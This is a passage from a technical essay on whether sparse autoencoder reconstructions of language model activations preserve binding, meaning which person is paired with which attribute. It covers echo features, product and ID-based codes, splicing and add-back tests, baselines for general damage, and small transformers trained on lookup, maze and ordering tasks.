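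If $A$ is random, the transformed directions $Av_i$ are nearly perpendicular to the originals $v_i$. An SAE trained on many such vectors should then find both sets, giving $2m$ directions for $m$ features (six for Alice, Bob and London). Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features. For a list of $k$ items, each with its own matrix, the SAE should find $km$ directions.

They also assume that each feature is present with probability $1/m$. With $m$ = 1,000, $x$ then contains one feature on average and $z$ contains two. The SAE needs 2,000 latents instead of 1,000, with about twice as many active at a time, but if it has them, it loses nothing. However, a person reading the latents may see two entries labeled "Bob" without realizing that one means "this is Bob" and the other "this belongs to Bob". The slots that Bogdan and Lindsey found, with nearly unrelated directions for the current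 and the previous character's trait, look much like echo features. Wattenberg and Viégas propose testing whether a single matrix maps a large number of latents onto their apparent duplicates, which would be strong evidence for this kind of binding.

Unlike the idealized $A$, however, a real attention head's matrix may be close to the identity, the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. If the cosine similarity between $v_i$ and $Av_i$ is 0.9, one latent halfway between them reconstructs either with a squared error of 5%. An SAE with too few latents could well merge the two. It would then keep 95% of that component but lose the information about whether Bob is the person at this token or the one this token belongs to.

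### Combinations from multiplying

A model could also bind $x$ and $y$ by multiplying them. The outer product $xy^T$ is a table with every entry of $x$ multiplied by every entry of $y$. It has $n^2$ numbers where the activation has room for $n$, so the model would have to compress it with some projection $\pi$. If $x = \sum_i a_i v_i$ and $y = \sum_j b_j v_j$, then

$$\pi(xy^T) = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, \pi(v_i v_j^T).$$

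In the product code, each ordered pair of features has its own direction. Three features give nine possible directions, and 1,000 give a million, of which a dictionary with 16,384 latents could hold 1.6%. More latents also have to be active at once. If $x$ contains three features and $y$ contains four, the product has twelve parts, compared with seven for the sum in the additive code.

Pairs of features are also rarer than the individual features. In Wattenberg and Viégas's example, "inspiring architecture", each word may be common enough for an SAE to learn, but the combination may not be. Suppose that "inspiring" applies at one token in 1,000 and "architecture" at one in 5,000, independently. A billion tokens of training data would then contain about a million examples of the first and 200,000 of the second, but only about 200 of both.

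This is the clearest way that dark matter, in the sense of features that dictionary learning can't find, could arise. But it requires both sides of the product to have many possible values, and in binding one side may have few. If the model multiplies 1,000 attributes by seven places in a list, there are only 7,000 pairs. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) analyzes a small transformer trained on the board game Othello, where 64 squares and three possible states give only 192 directions.

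Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, derive an SAE for representations of text that are sums of products $f_i \otimes r_i$, where the filler $f_i$ stands for a word and the role $r_i$ for its position. If the role vectors are linearly independent, then for each role $r_j$ there is a vector $u_j$ whose dot product is 1 with $r_j$ and 0 with every other role. Multiplying the sum by $u_j$ leaves only the filler in that role, which can then be compared with a particular word to check whether that word is there. Both steps are linear, so one latent's encoder weights can do them together, and an SAE with one latent per filler and role can represent the whole structure. The SAEs that Zhang and McCoy built this way reconstructed nearly as well as trained ones. However, they describe as "hopelessly large" the number of latents needed to cover every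 word in every syntactic position.

An SAE may learn a latent for a common pair of features even when the model only adds the two together. Suppose two perpendicular features of size 1 always occur together. Two separate latents need activation values that sum to 2, while a single latent along the diagonal needs a value of only 1.41 for the same reconstruction. An ordinary penalty on the summed values therefore favors the single latent. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a 2024 post by Evan Anders and three colleagues, reports that SAEs largely kept learning such combinations even when 75% of the training examples showed one true feature alone. So a latent for a pair doesn't prove that the model multiplies the features, and we have little reason to expect a latent for a pairing that a text has just invented, such as Bob and London.

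### IDs without fixed values

A model can match Bob with London as long as their binding IDs are close to each other and far from those of Alice and Paris. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that the IDs don't have to be the same from one text to the next. If they vary more or less at random, dictionary learning has no cluster to find.

If binding IDs were arbitrary in each text, SAE latents would be hard to interpret, but the reconstruction would not necessarily be worse. Suppose the IDs are points on a circle. One text uses the angles 10° and 190° for its first and second pairs, another uses 265° and 85°, and a third uses 140° and 320°. The pairs are distinguishable in every text, but no direction, and therefore no latent, represents "second pair" in all three. The SAE can still reconstruct all six points with only four latents, two pointing in opposite directions along each axis. For example,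 it can reconstruct the ID at 85° as 0.09 along the first axis and 1.00 along the second.

They do make it worse when the IDs range over many directions. Ma and colleagues prove this for a signal of typical size $s$ that varies randomly over $d$ perpendicular directions, under a penalty $\lambda$ on the summed values. Even if the dictionary contains all $d$ directions, the average squared length that the SAE recovers is at most

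$$s^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{d}}{2s}.$$

With $s$ = 1 and $\lambda$ = 0.5, this is 48% of the signal's squared length for 16 directions and 1.4% for 100. A signal of the same size along one direction would keep three quarters of its length. Spreading the same signal over more directions makes each component smaller, until the penalty removes nearly all of them. Ma and colleagues have a similar result for TopK, where the SAE recovers at most 17% with $K$ = 10 and 1,000 directions.

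The theorem is about varied wording in passages of reasoning, but the mathematics applies equally to random ID vectors. It does little to limit how well order information survives, because the grid of entity and relation numbers takes up only two to five directions. With four directions and the same $\lambda$, the formula sets no limit at all. The theorem matters more for the pointers that distinguish one entity from another, which must take many different values. A pointer to a common name could still survive if the dictionary has a latent for that name's pointer, a possibility the theorem doesn't take into account.

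### The case for survival

In pretrained models, binding IDs seem less arbitrary than they could be, since they follow the order of the pairs and carry over between several tasks.

An SAE assumes that each activation is a sum of a few recurring vectors, and values such as "second in the list" suit that assumption. "Second in the list" can recur in every list with at least two items, while "London, second in the list" recurs only in the few lists that mention London there. If the model adds order to content, seven places and 1,000 attributes need 1,007 latents, instead of the 7,000 needed with one latent per combination. In a grid of the kind that Dai and colleagues found, seven entities and five relations would need 12 latents if the axes add, and 35 with one latent per cell.

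The training data still matter because they determine how often a feature occurs. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that SAEs recover the true features when these are extremely sparse, but not in general. A feature that marks an item as second in a list is probably rare enough in ordinary text. In a data set made up entirely of two-item lists, half of the attribute tokens would carry it, so it would no longer be extremely sparse.

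SAEs can still learn some frequent features. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studies latents that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. These often come in pairs with opposite directions, like the pairs that covered the two axes of the circle. When Sun and colleagues removed these latents' directions from the activations and trained a new SAE, far fewer such latents appeared, so they reflect the model rather than a quirk of training. Some of them track the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text.

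Some SAE latents have no fixed meaning. In one pair from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such directions and had another language model judge which latent's topic each continuation matched. For this pair, the judge answered "unclear" 4% of the time when it saw examples from the same text and 71% of the time when the examples came from other texts. Sun and colleagues do not claim to have found a binding mechanism, but their result weakens the argument from arbitrary IDs, because it shows that an SAE can learn a direction even if its meaning changes from text to text.

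*Order by Scale* presents a small transformer that uses an encoding Wattenberg and Viégas do not describe. It represents order by relative size, so that $2x + y$ and $x + 2y$ would stand for opposite orders. An SAE needs no extra latents for this, but both orders activate the same latents and differ only in the latents' values. In a later study of the same toy model, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition*, the value of one latent correlated at 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first input than to the second. An analysis that records only whether each latent is active would miss the order, even if the reconstruction were perfect.

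### What each hypothesis predicts

Binding makes up a larger share of the reconstruction error than of the activation if the SAE loses binding at a higher rate than everything else. If binding is a fraction $b$ of the activation and the SAE loses a fraction $L$ of that binding, binding makes up $bL/\text{FVU}$ of the error. With $b$ = 0.02, an FVU of 0.15 and all binding lost, that is 13%, more than six times its share of the activation, though the other 87% of the error is unrelated to binding. If the SAE loses binding at the same rate as everything else, $L$ equals the FVU and binding's share of the error is $b$.

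| Hypothesis | Answers after splicing | Single latents | Binding in the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, with $A$ far from the identity | Correct, if enough latents can be active | Separate latents for the same concept in each role | No excess |
| Sums, with $A$ close to the identity | Confuse the roles | One latent fires in both roles | The difference between the roles |
| Products of many values | Correct for common pairs, poor for rare ones | Latents for common pairs only | The rare pairs |
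| Arbitrary IDs in a few directions | Correct | Frequently active, with no fixed meaning | Little |
| Arbitrary IDs in many directions | Near chance | None for the IDs | Most of the IDs |
| A few recurring order values, large enough to keep | Correct | One for each place in the list, or a graded one for order | Little |
| A binding mark too small or too rare to keep | Near chance | None | A large excess |
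| Order by relative size | Correct, if the values are accurate | The same latents for both orders, with different values | Errors in the values |

Splicing alone can't distinguish all of these possibilities, since several rows predict correct answers and two predict answers near chance. Changing the SAE would help distinguish them. Allowing more active latents should recover a small mark, or IDs that range over many directions, as long as the dictionary has the right entries. Recovering rare pairs requires a larger dictionary and more training data.

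Changing the text can also test whether the dictionary stores pairs of particular words and positions or stores order separately. If it stores pairs, splicing in the reconstruction should reduce accuracy more when the text uses rare names and attributes, even if the model's original accuracy is the same. If it stores order separately, word choice should matter much less, but accuracy should fall more for late positions in a list than for early ones, because few texts contain lists of fifteen or more items.

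## How to tell lost binding from general damage

Splicing a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction into a language model makes the model somewhat worse at predicting text. If the model then matches people with cities less accurately, the reconstruction may have lost the pairings, or it may have damaged the model generally, with the pairing task failing first. Accuracy on the pairing task alone can't distinguish these cases, so an experimenter has to compare it with results from tasks that don't require binding and perturbations that leave binding intact.

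### Sufficiency and necessity

Makelov and colleagues test reconstructions in two ways. In the sufficiency test they replace the activation $x$ with its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and measure how far performance on a task falls. This is ordinary splicing, scored on the task. In the necessity test they take the reconstruction away and leave the error, so that the model runs on

$$\bar{x} + (x - \hat{x}),$$

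where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation over the task's prompts. They compare the result with mean ablation, in which the model runs on $\bar{x}$ alone. They prefer the mean to a zero vector because it keeps what all the prompts share, such as grammar, and loses only what distinguishes them. If $m$ is the average logit difference, the score is

$$1 - \frac{|m_{\text{ablated}} - m_{\text{error}}|}{|m_{\text{ablated}} - m_{\text{clean}}|}.$$

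A score of 1 means the model does no better with the error than without it, so the error contains nothing the model can use for the task.

For binding, this necessity test can mislead. In the toy example with one active latent, the error at "London" is (0, 0, −0.5) and the mean is (2, 2, 0), so the model runs on (2, 2, −0.5). The mark that points to Bob is intact, but the test has removed the city's identity, leaving it half Paris and half London. The question requires both the pairing and the cities, so the model can't answer it, just as it can't with the mean alone. The necessity score is therefore a perfect 1, even though the reconstruction contained no binding.

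The choice of mean also matters. In texts that list the pairs in order, the second city always belongs to the second person. Ablating with the mean over second cities alone averages out the differences between cities but keeps the ID of the second pair, so the binding remains. Using a single mean over first and second cities removes it.

### The recovered fraction

The recovered fraction works for the accuracy or the logit difference as well as for the loss:

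$$R = \frac{\text{spliced score} - \text{ablated score}}{\text{clean score} - \text{ablated score}}.$$

For the ablation, *SharedSAE* replaces activations with their mean, while *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) and *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) replace them with zeros. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction looks good. Their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 scores 98.2% against zero ablation, but with it spliced in, GPT-4 predicts text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

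An example with invented numbers shows how little such a score depends on binding. Suppose a model's average loss on ordinary text is 3.00 normally, 8.00 after ablation and 3.10 after a splice. The recovered fraction is (8.00 − 3.10)/(8.00 − 3.00), or 98%. On texts about two people, the same model prefers the right city to the wrong one in 95% of questions. This falls to 50%, which is chance, after either ablation or the splice, so the recovered fraction for binding is zero.

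The two results are compatible. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on a pairing, and the splice lowers the model's probability for the correct city there from 95% to 50%. The loss at that token rises from 0.05 to 0.69, which adds about 0.0006 to the average loss. Repairing the binding completely would raise the overall recovered fraction by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

Deshpande found a milder version of this in GPT-2 small. On ordinary text, the modified SAEs changed the model's next-token probabilities 1 to 3% less than standard SAEs did, as measured by KL divergence, but they did worse on the task about who receives something.

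The binding score should compare only the cities in the text. If any word counts as an answer, accuracy after ablation is close to zero instead of 50%. A model that still has both cities but has lost the pairing will guess between them and be right half the time. With that near-zero baseline, its recovered fraction would be 50/95, or 53%, with no binding left. The two scoring methods give different results even without a splice. Makelov and colleagues report that GPT-2 small gave the right name in about 91% of their prompts but scored it above the wrong name in about 99%, because a third word sometimes outranked both.

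### A matched task without binding

If a reconstruction recovers 98% of the loss but none of the binding, it might still have damaged other abilities as much as binding. The loss averages over many tokens that the model can predict from the words just before them, and performance might drop just as much on any task that depends on a particular earlier fact.

A better comparison keeps the question and the answer but removes the second person: "Alice lives in Paris. The weather is mild. Where does Alice live?" The model still has to find the city and output it, but it no longer has to match people to cities. If the splice barely affects performance on this task but ruins it on the two-person task, the reconstruction must have kept the city and enough of the information the model needs to answer questions.

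The task with one person is also easier, so its accuracy can fall less even if the splice does no particular damage to binding. Suppose the average logit difference between Paris and London is 6 in the text with one person, where nothing suggests London, and 2 in the text with two. If the splice adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to both, accuracy is 99.9% on the first and 84% on the second. Experimenters should therefore report the change in the logit difference and its spread, and preferably choose a control that is equally hard for the intact model. For example, they could keep both original sentences and ask which of the two cities is in England. To answer, the model needs to represent both cities and choose between them, but it doesn't need to know which person is paired with which city.

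### Perturbations of equal size

Another control replaces the SAE's error with a random vector of the same length. If the SAE's error ruins binding and the random vector doesn't, but both harm the matched task about equally, then the direction of the error is responsible for the lost binding. The random direction is hard to choose, and the choice has caused a dispute about whether SAE errors are unusually harmful in general.

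The dispute began with the finding that SAE reconstructions changed GPT-2's output much more than random vectors at the same distance from the original activation. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) reproduced this but explains why the comparison may be unfair. The random directions were isotropic, meaning equally likely to point anywhere, whereas real activations vary far more along some directions than others. Much of an isotropic perturbation may therefore lie along directions to which the model is insensitive.

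Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, tried a more realistic baseline. They drew random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. They then pushed a real activation toward either one of these or another real activation, and the output changed sooner when the target was real. But a push from $x$ toward a target $t$ goes along $t - x$, so it also subtracts some of $x$, which an SAE's error need not do.

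Lee and Heimersheim removed this flaw by pushing along $x_1 - x_2$, the difference between two unrelated activations. Over about two million tokens, these pushes did less harm than the ones that subtracted $x$, but more than isotropic ones. The harm was about the same whether $x_1$ and $x_2$ were real activations or drawn at random with matching covariance. The harm from SAE reconstructions was generally close to this new baseline, and nearly equal to it in layer 6, though the comparison varied considerably between layers. Heimersheim has since noted in the earlier report that the flaw may largely explain its result about directions. Engels and colleagues say the excess harm disappeared, which slightly overstates the result given the variation between layers.

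For a test of binding, then, the difference between two other activations is the best of these baselines, with one precaution. In the additive form of binding IDs, the difference between two city activations is

$$x_1 - x_2 = f_A(a_1) - f_A(a_2) + b_A(k_1) - b_A(k_2).$$

The last two terms cancel when both cities come from the same position in their lists. Otherwise they remain, and the supposedly neutral push changes the binding.

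Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found that random activations built from SAE latents do not behave like real activations. Even after they matched statistical and geometric properties of the latents, the mixtures lacked the plateaus that surround real activations, which are regions where the output hardly changes. In one of Heimersheim and Mendel's examples, the output barely moved until a random perturbation had turned the activation by about 40 degrees.

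Because of plateaus, harm isn't proportional to the size of the error. A few large errors can do more damage than many small ones with the same total variance, so the random vector should match the length of the SAE's error at each token, not just on average. Even then, independent random vectors don't reproduce the relationship between the SAE's errors at different tokens. An SAE might shift both cities' activations in the same direction, which leaves the distance between their IDs unchanged, or it might move them closer together. Feng and Steinhardt's results suggest that only the second would cause binding errors.

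Another kind of baseline tests whether a good result depends on fully training the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with the encoder or decoder fixed at random values, or with the decoder's directions kept close to random starting points. These SAEs explained 79% of the variance, while fully trained ones explained 85%. On a test of targeted edits to the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72. If binding survived equally well in such an SAE with a similar FVU, its survival in an ordinary SAE would not be evidence that training had found directions for it.

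### Adding back part of the error

The most specific test restores only the part of the error that lies in the binding subspace. If $P$ is the projection onto that subspace, the model runs on

$$\hat{x} + P(x - \hat{x}).$$

In the toy example with one active latent, this adds (0, 0, −0.5) to (0, 4, 0) and restores the original activation. In a real model most of the error remains, so general damage should remain too. The experimenter should estimate the subspace from the original activations on separate texts, for instance with Feng and Steinhardt's difference vectors, because a search for the directions that best restore the answers could find ones that simply favor the right city. The restoration should also be limited to the people and cities in the text, because at the last token the error may contain a pointer to the answer.

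The next table gives invented results for two SAEs that both reduce accuracy on two-person texts to chance. For both SAEs, the binding part makes up 2% of the error's squared length.

| Run | Accuracy if the SAE loses binding | Accuracy if the damage is general |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, original activations | 95% | 95% |
| Two people, reconstruction | 50% | 50% |
| One person, reconstruction | 97% | 60% |
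| Two people, original plus a random push of the error's length | 88% | 53% |
| Two people, reconstruction plus the binding part of the error | 91% | 52% |
| Two people, reconstruction plus another part of the error, equally long | 51% | 52% |

For the first SAE, adding back 2% of the error closes 41 of the 45 percentage points between the spliced and the original accuracy, or 91% of the gap. Engels and colleagues made a similar comparison but divided the error differently. They ran Gemma 2 9B on reconstructions plus either the part of the error that a linear map can predict from the activation or the remaining part, and each reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size. If the SAE lost binding in particular, the part of the error restored in the add-back test should help far out of proportion to its size on the pairing task, but not on ordinary text.

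Swapping the restored parts gives a further check. If the experimenter adds the binding part of the error at "Paris" to the reconstruction of "London", and vice versa, the model should now place Bob in Paris. A general improvement in the activations would not easily explain this reversal.

A failed add-back is harder to interpret because the SAE may have damaged something else that retrieval needs, or the chosen directions may have missed part of the binding. The second explanation is plausible in long lists, where models also rely on pointers that must distinguish many entities.

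### Probes on the error

A simpler experiment is to train a linear probe to read the pairing from the error. Success shows that the error contains some binding information, but not that binding information is concentrated in it, because a probe can amplify a faint signal. Suppose an SAE shrinks every activation's deviation from the mean by 10%. The error is then $0.1(x - \bar{x})$, and a probe with weights ten times larger can read from it anything that it could read from $x$. The probe could therefore recover the pairing even though the SAE shrank all information equally. Shrinkage of this size is plausible, since Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the originals, although shrinkage is only part of the reconstruction error.

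Dividing binding's share of the error, $bL/\text{FVU}$, by its share of the activation, $b$, shows whether the error is concentrated in binding. The result, $L/\text{FVU}$, is the rate at which the SAE loses binding relative to the activation as a whole. For the SAE that shrinks everything, $L$ and the FVU are both 0.01, so the ratio is 1. For the toy SAE with one active latent, it is 8.25/0.25, or 33. The ratio includes everything in the chosen directions, even content unrelated to the pairing, and doesn't depend on whether the model uses that content. A high ratio would be much more convincing if adding back the same part of the error also restored the answers.

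Probes refitted on the reconstruction may find binding information that the model can no longer use. Deshpande proves that if a reconstruction rotates all activations in the same way, refitted linear probes of a standard kind make exactly the same predictions as before. The model's later layers can't be refitted, so the rotated activations could be useless to them.

### Confounds

Retrieval depends on several tokens at once, so small losses compound. To answer the question about Bob, the model may need usable information at both people, both cities and the name in the question. If each of these five survives a splice with probability 0.9, independently, all five survive 59% of the time. A task that needs only two of them would be intact 81% of the time. The splice would then hurt the pairing task more, even though the SAE preserves binding as well as it preserves other information at each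 token. The damage matters to anyone who wants to run the model on reconstructions, whatever its cause. Experimenters can look for the cause by splicing at one token at a time and checking whether the separate losses account for the joint one.

Splicing into an attention output can affect the model too little, because the residual stream still carries whatever earlier layers wrote to it and other heads may take over. Makelov and colleagues note that GPT-2 small has backup heads for their task, which makes it risky to intervene on one component at a time, so they replace the activations of a whole group of heads together. The ablated score shows whether a test has this problem. If accuracy is 95% before ablation and 93% after it, the model hardly needed that component for the task. A spliced accuracy of 94% would then give a recovered fraction of 50%, but that figure would be almost meaningless.

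The test prompts usually differ from the text on which the SAE was trained, so a low binding score may reflect unfamiliar prompts. Makelov and colleagues trained some SAEs on their task's prompts and others on web text, and the SAEs trained on web text did notably worse in the sufficiency and necessity tests. Comparing against the matched task helps to check for this problem, because its prompts are almost equally unfamiliar. Measuring the FVU on the test prompts also helps. Training a second SAE on such prompts tests something slightly different, because it also makes binding far more common in the training data. If the second SAE keeps the pairing, the first probably lost it because pairings were rare in its training text, not because a sparse dictionary can't represent them.

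Short prompts can also make reconstructions look better than they would in long documents. SAEs reconstruct tokens near the start of a text more easily, and Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of every text for this reason. A two-sentence test about Alice and Bob falls entirely within those first 200 tokens.

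## Small transformers trained to bind

Researchers studying a pretrained model need elaborate controls, partly because they don't know every step the model takes from the text to the answer. A small transformer trained on a single pairing task is easier to understand. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* works out how such a model finds its answers, then examines how an SAE affects them.

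### A lookup with a known mechanism

The model in *Investigating Relational Composition* has two layers with two attention heads each, a residual stream of 256 numbers and no MLP layers. A prompt lists five to eight facts, each consisting of an entity, a relation, another entity and a comma, roughly "Alice lives-in Paris,". It then gives a relation followed by a first entity, and the model has to output the second entity. According to the paper, reversing the order of the entity and relation in the question stops the model from simply continuing a sequence it has already seen. After training on 16 million examples, the model answered every test question correctly.

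The model stores each fact at the comma that ends it. One head in the first layer writes the address there (the first entity and the relation), and the other writes the payload (the entity to output). Linear probes read the address from the address head and the payload from the payload head with 100% accuracy, but could not read the payload from the address head. Before the first layer, a probe at the comma got the payload right 1.13% of the time, about chance for 100 possible entities.

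To see how the model builds an address, the team averaged the address head's output for each of 1,000 combinations of entity and relation and fitted

$$\text{address}(E, R) \approx \mu + u_E + v_R.$$

The sum of a shared mean, an entity vector and a relation vector explained 99.8% of the variance between the averages. The lowest cosine similarity between a real address and its prediction was 0.992. The model therefore composes its addresses from a small set of parts. Feng and Steinhardt proposed a sum of the same form for pretrained models, but one of their terms represents an abstract number for the pair. Here, the entity and relation vectors both identify something in the text.

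The address and the payload belong together because they are at the same comma. In the second layer, each head compares a query from the question mark with a key from every comma. In both heads, the correct comma scored highest in every test prompt, ahead of the highest-scoring wrong comma by about 103 on average. Pairing one head's queries with the other head's keys did little better than chance.

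The team then copied an address that matched the question onto the comma of a different fact, the distractor. With two matching commas, the model was uncertain between their payloads. When the team also corrupted the original address, the model chose the distractor's payload. The logit difference, here the distractor's score minus the correct answer's, went from −24.46 to +24.49, so the model was about as confident in the wrong answer as it had been in the right one. Neither payload had moved, which is strong evidence that the model uses the address to choose its answer.

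### What full accuracy means here

The team trained two SAEs on activations at the commas, one on the address head's output and one on the residual stream after the first layer. Each had 1,024 latents, with an average of eight active per token. They were BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest values across a batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. The SAE for the address head explained about 99.9% of the variance, and the one for the residual stream explained 99.7%.

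An SAE this accurate at the address head was almost certain to preserve the model's full accuracy on the task. The head's output carries little besides the address, so the SAE could hardly lose the address and still meet the variance bound.

Accuracy is also an insensitive measure in this model. A logit difference of 24.46 makes the correct answer about 40 billion times as probable as the distractor. If a reconstruction halved that difference, the correct answer would still be about 200,000 times as probable, and accuracy would not change. The logit difference after the splice would better measure how much of the address signal the SAE preserved.

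### Is the address missing from the latents?

To find out whether single latents expose the variables, the team took each possible value, such as one entity, and looked for the latent that identified it best. They scored each latent by F1, which combines precision (how many of its activations are correct) with recall (how many instances of the target it catches):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

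In the residual stream, the average best score was 0.958 for the payload but 0.195 for the joint address. At the address head, it was 0.585 for the entity and 0.778 for the relation.

The low F1 of 0.195 is about what a clean code for entities and relations would produce. With 100 entities, the 1,000 addresses imply ten relations. Suppose an SAE has a perfect latent for Alice and all relations are equally common. The latent fires on every fact about Alice, and a tenth of those facts have the address "Alice, lives in". Its recall for this address is 1 and its precision is 0.1, so its F1 is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. An SAE with perfect latents, one for each entity and one for each relation, would therefore score about 0.18 on the joint address, even though two active latents together identify the whole address. By comparison, a latent that fired at every comma would score about 0.002.

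Training also put little pressure on the SAE to learn a latent for each address. Separate latents for 100 entities, ten relations and 100 payloads would take up only 210 of the dictionary's 1,024 latents, while 1,000 addresses and 100 payloads would need 1,100. Dictionary size is only part of the explanation, since 924 addresses could still have had their own latents. The SAE was also allowed eight active latents at each comma, where there were only three variables, so combining the entity and the relation in one latent was not needed to stay within the limit.

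The SAEs in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* did learn such combinations, but they were trained with a penalty that favors them. Readers of that post objected that nothing in the SAEs' training data distinguished the features the experimenters considered the true ones. Evan Anders, who led the work, agreed that in one of the data sets the real features weren't the ones he had claimed. A similar objection applies to grading an SAE on 1,000 joint addresses when the model builds them from 110 parts.

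However, if the SAE had learned those 110 parts cleanly, the entity and relation scores at the address head would be close to 1. The scores of some idealized dictionaries show what the measured values could mean:

| Latents for the address | Entity F1 | Relation F1 | Joint address F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per entity and one per relation | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| One per joint address | 0.18 | 0.02 | 1 |
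| Two per entity, each for half the relations, and one per relation | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |
| One per two entities, and one per relation | 0.67 | 1 | 0.10 |

The score of 0.778 for relations rules out a dictionary made up only of joint addresses. The 0.585 for entities could mean that the SAE split each entity across several latents or that it merged several entities into one latent. The joint score would help tell these apart, but the write-up gives it only for the residual stream.

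That score suggests a mixed code. An entity latent that ignores the relation and has an F1 of 0.585 can score at most 0.16 on the joint address. The write-up describes the address latents as less clean in the residual stream than at the address head. If that is right, an average of 0.195 means that some of them also respond partly to the relation. The same average could also arise if about a fifth of the addresses had nearly perfect latents and the rest had almost none. So the SAE seems to have missed the model's simple division into entity and relation, but this average is not evidence that the address is absent.

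One possible cause is the number of active latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reports results for SAEs trained on artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with 11 active latents recovered the features exactly. With 18, many latents were still correct but others mixed several features, and with 5 every latent was affected. The SAE at the address head had eight active latents for two variables, so it may have had too many. But the SAE in the residual stream had eight for three variables, and its payload latents were almost perfect. If this explanation is right, retraining the SAE at the address head with two active latents should raise the entity and relation scores toward 1.

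If the same 100 entities can appear first or second in a fact, the payload score also shows that the SAE separates an entity's two roles. A latent that fired for London in either position would be wrong half the time as a payload latent and would score 0.67. The measured score is 0.958, so most payloads have a latent separate from any that fires for the same entity in the address, as the theory of echo features predicts.

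### Mazes, where one latent can hold a pair

SAEs can also find a single latent for each pair. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained six-layer transformers to find paths through mazes described in text. Each description lists pairs of connected neighboring cells, with semicolons between the pairs. Heads in the first layer move information about both cells to the semicolon that follows them, much as the heads in the fact-lookup model move a fact to its comma.

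Spies and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream after the first layer, and replacing the activations with the reconstructions did not change the models' behavior. In one model, nicknamed Terry, each connection had a single latent. In another, Stan, each connection had its own latent plus a general one for semicolons. Switching these latents on or off changed the paths the models produced, though switching one on worked better than switching one off.

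The number of pairs may explain the difference from the address study. Only neighboring cells can be connected, so a seven by seven grid has 84 possible connections, far fewer than the 1,000 addresses. Each connection recurs often enough to justify its own latent. The SAEs were also trained with a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed limit of eight active latents, which more strongly favors representing a pair with one latent.

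Spies and colleagues identified the latents by training decision trees, which can combine several latents in one prediction, and this is how they noticed Stan's two-part code. A decision tree on the address SAE could similarly show whether an entity latent and a relation latent together identify the address, which an F1 score for single latents cannot show.

### Order carried by magnitude

The address model and the maze models represent different content along different directions. The transformer in *Order by Scale* instead represents order by relative size. It has to compress a pair of tokens into one vector and then copy them in the right order, which it does by adding the two tokens' vectors with unequal weights. It doesn't use a separate direction for each position, as the additive binding described by Wattenberg and Viégas would require.

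An attention head can easily produce such a code, because its output is a weighted average of what it reads. For example, a head that gives 60% of its attention to a token with vector $x$ and 40% to one with vector $y$ outputs $0.6x + 0.4y$. If $x$ and $y$ are perpendicular and have length 1, this output has a squared length of 0.52. A reconstruction of $0.5x + 0.5y$ has a squared error of only 0.02, about 4% of the squared length, but it loses the order completely. Shrinking both weights by 10% preserves the order, as does subtracting 0.1 from each. Whether an SAE preserves the order therefore depends mainly on how its error in one weight differs from its error in the other.

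*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* tested SAEs on this model. One latent's value had a correlation of 0.807 with the difference in attention, while 98% of latents in the same SAE had correlations below 0.004 in absolute value. Scaling that one latent made the model swap 49.8% of all its outputs, or 77.8% of those for which the latent was active, which implies that it was active for about 64% of outputs. This intervention is much stronger evidence than the correlation alone, because it shows that changing the latent's value can change the order of the output.

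It is somewhat surprising that one latent does this for so many token pairs. If the vector contained only the two tokens' weighted vectors, the relative values of two token latents would encode order, and each pair of tokens would have a different pair of latents. Some other part of the activation may vary with attention in the same way for all tokens. For example, the head might average the tokens' positional information with the same weights as the tokens themselves. If so, the model does have something close to a separate direction for order.

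Absolute magnitude can also encode order. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent networks, an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time into a single state, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens. The smallest networks stored every token along the same set of directions but at a different scale for each position. They call these "onion representations" because the network reads out the token with the largest scale first, removes it and then reads out the next. In a network with 64 units, editing a token at the scale for its position produced the intended sequence 87% of the time, while methods that looked for separate linear subspaces succeeded at most 1% of the time. In networks with 512 or more units, separate subspaces for each position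 worked in at least 91% of cases.

An onion would be a difficult case for an SAE. If each token had half the scale of the one before, the ninth token's squared length would be 1/65,536 of the first's, so dropping it would barely affect the reconstruction error. A repeated token would also add to the same latent twice, at two different scales. But this code is poorly suited to questions about who lives where. Csordás and colleagues note that it works for recalling a sequence in order or in reverse, but not for retrieving an arbitrary item directly. They did not test whether transformers use it.

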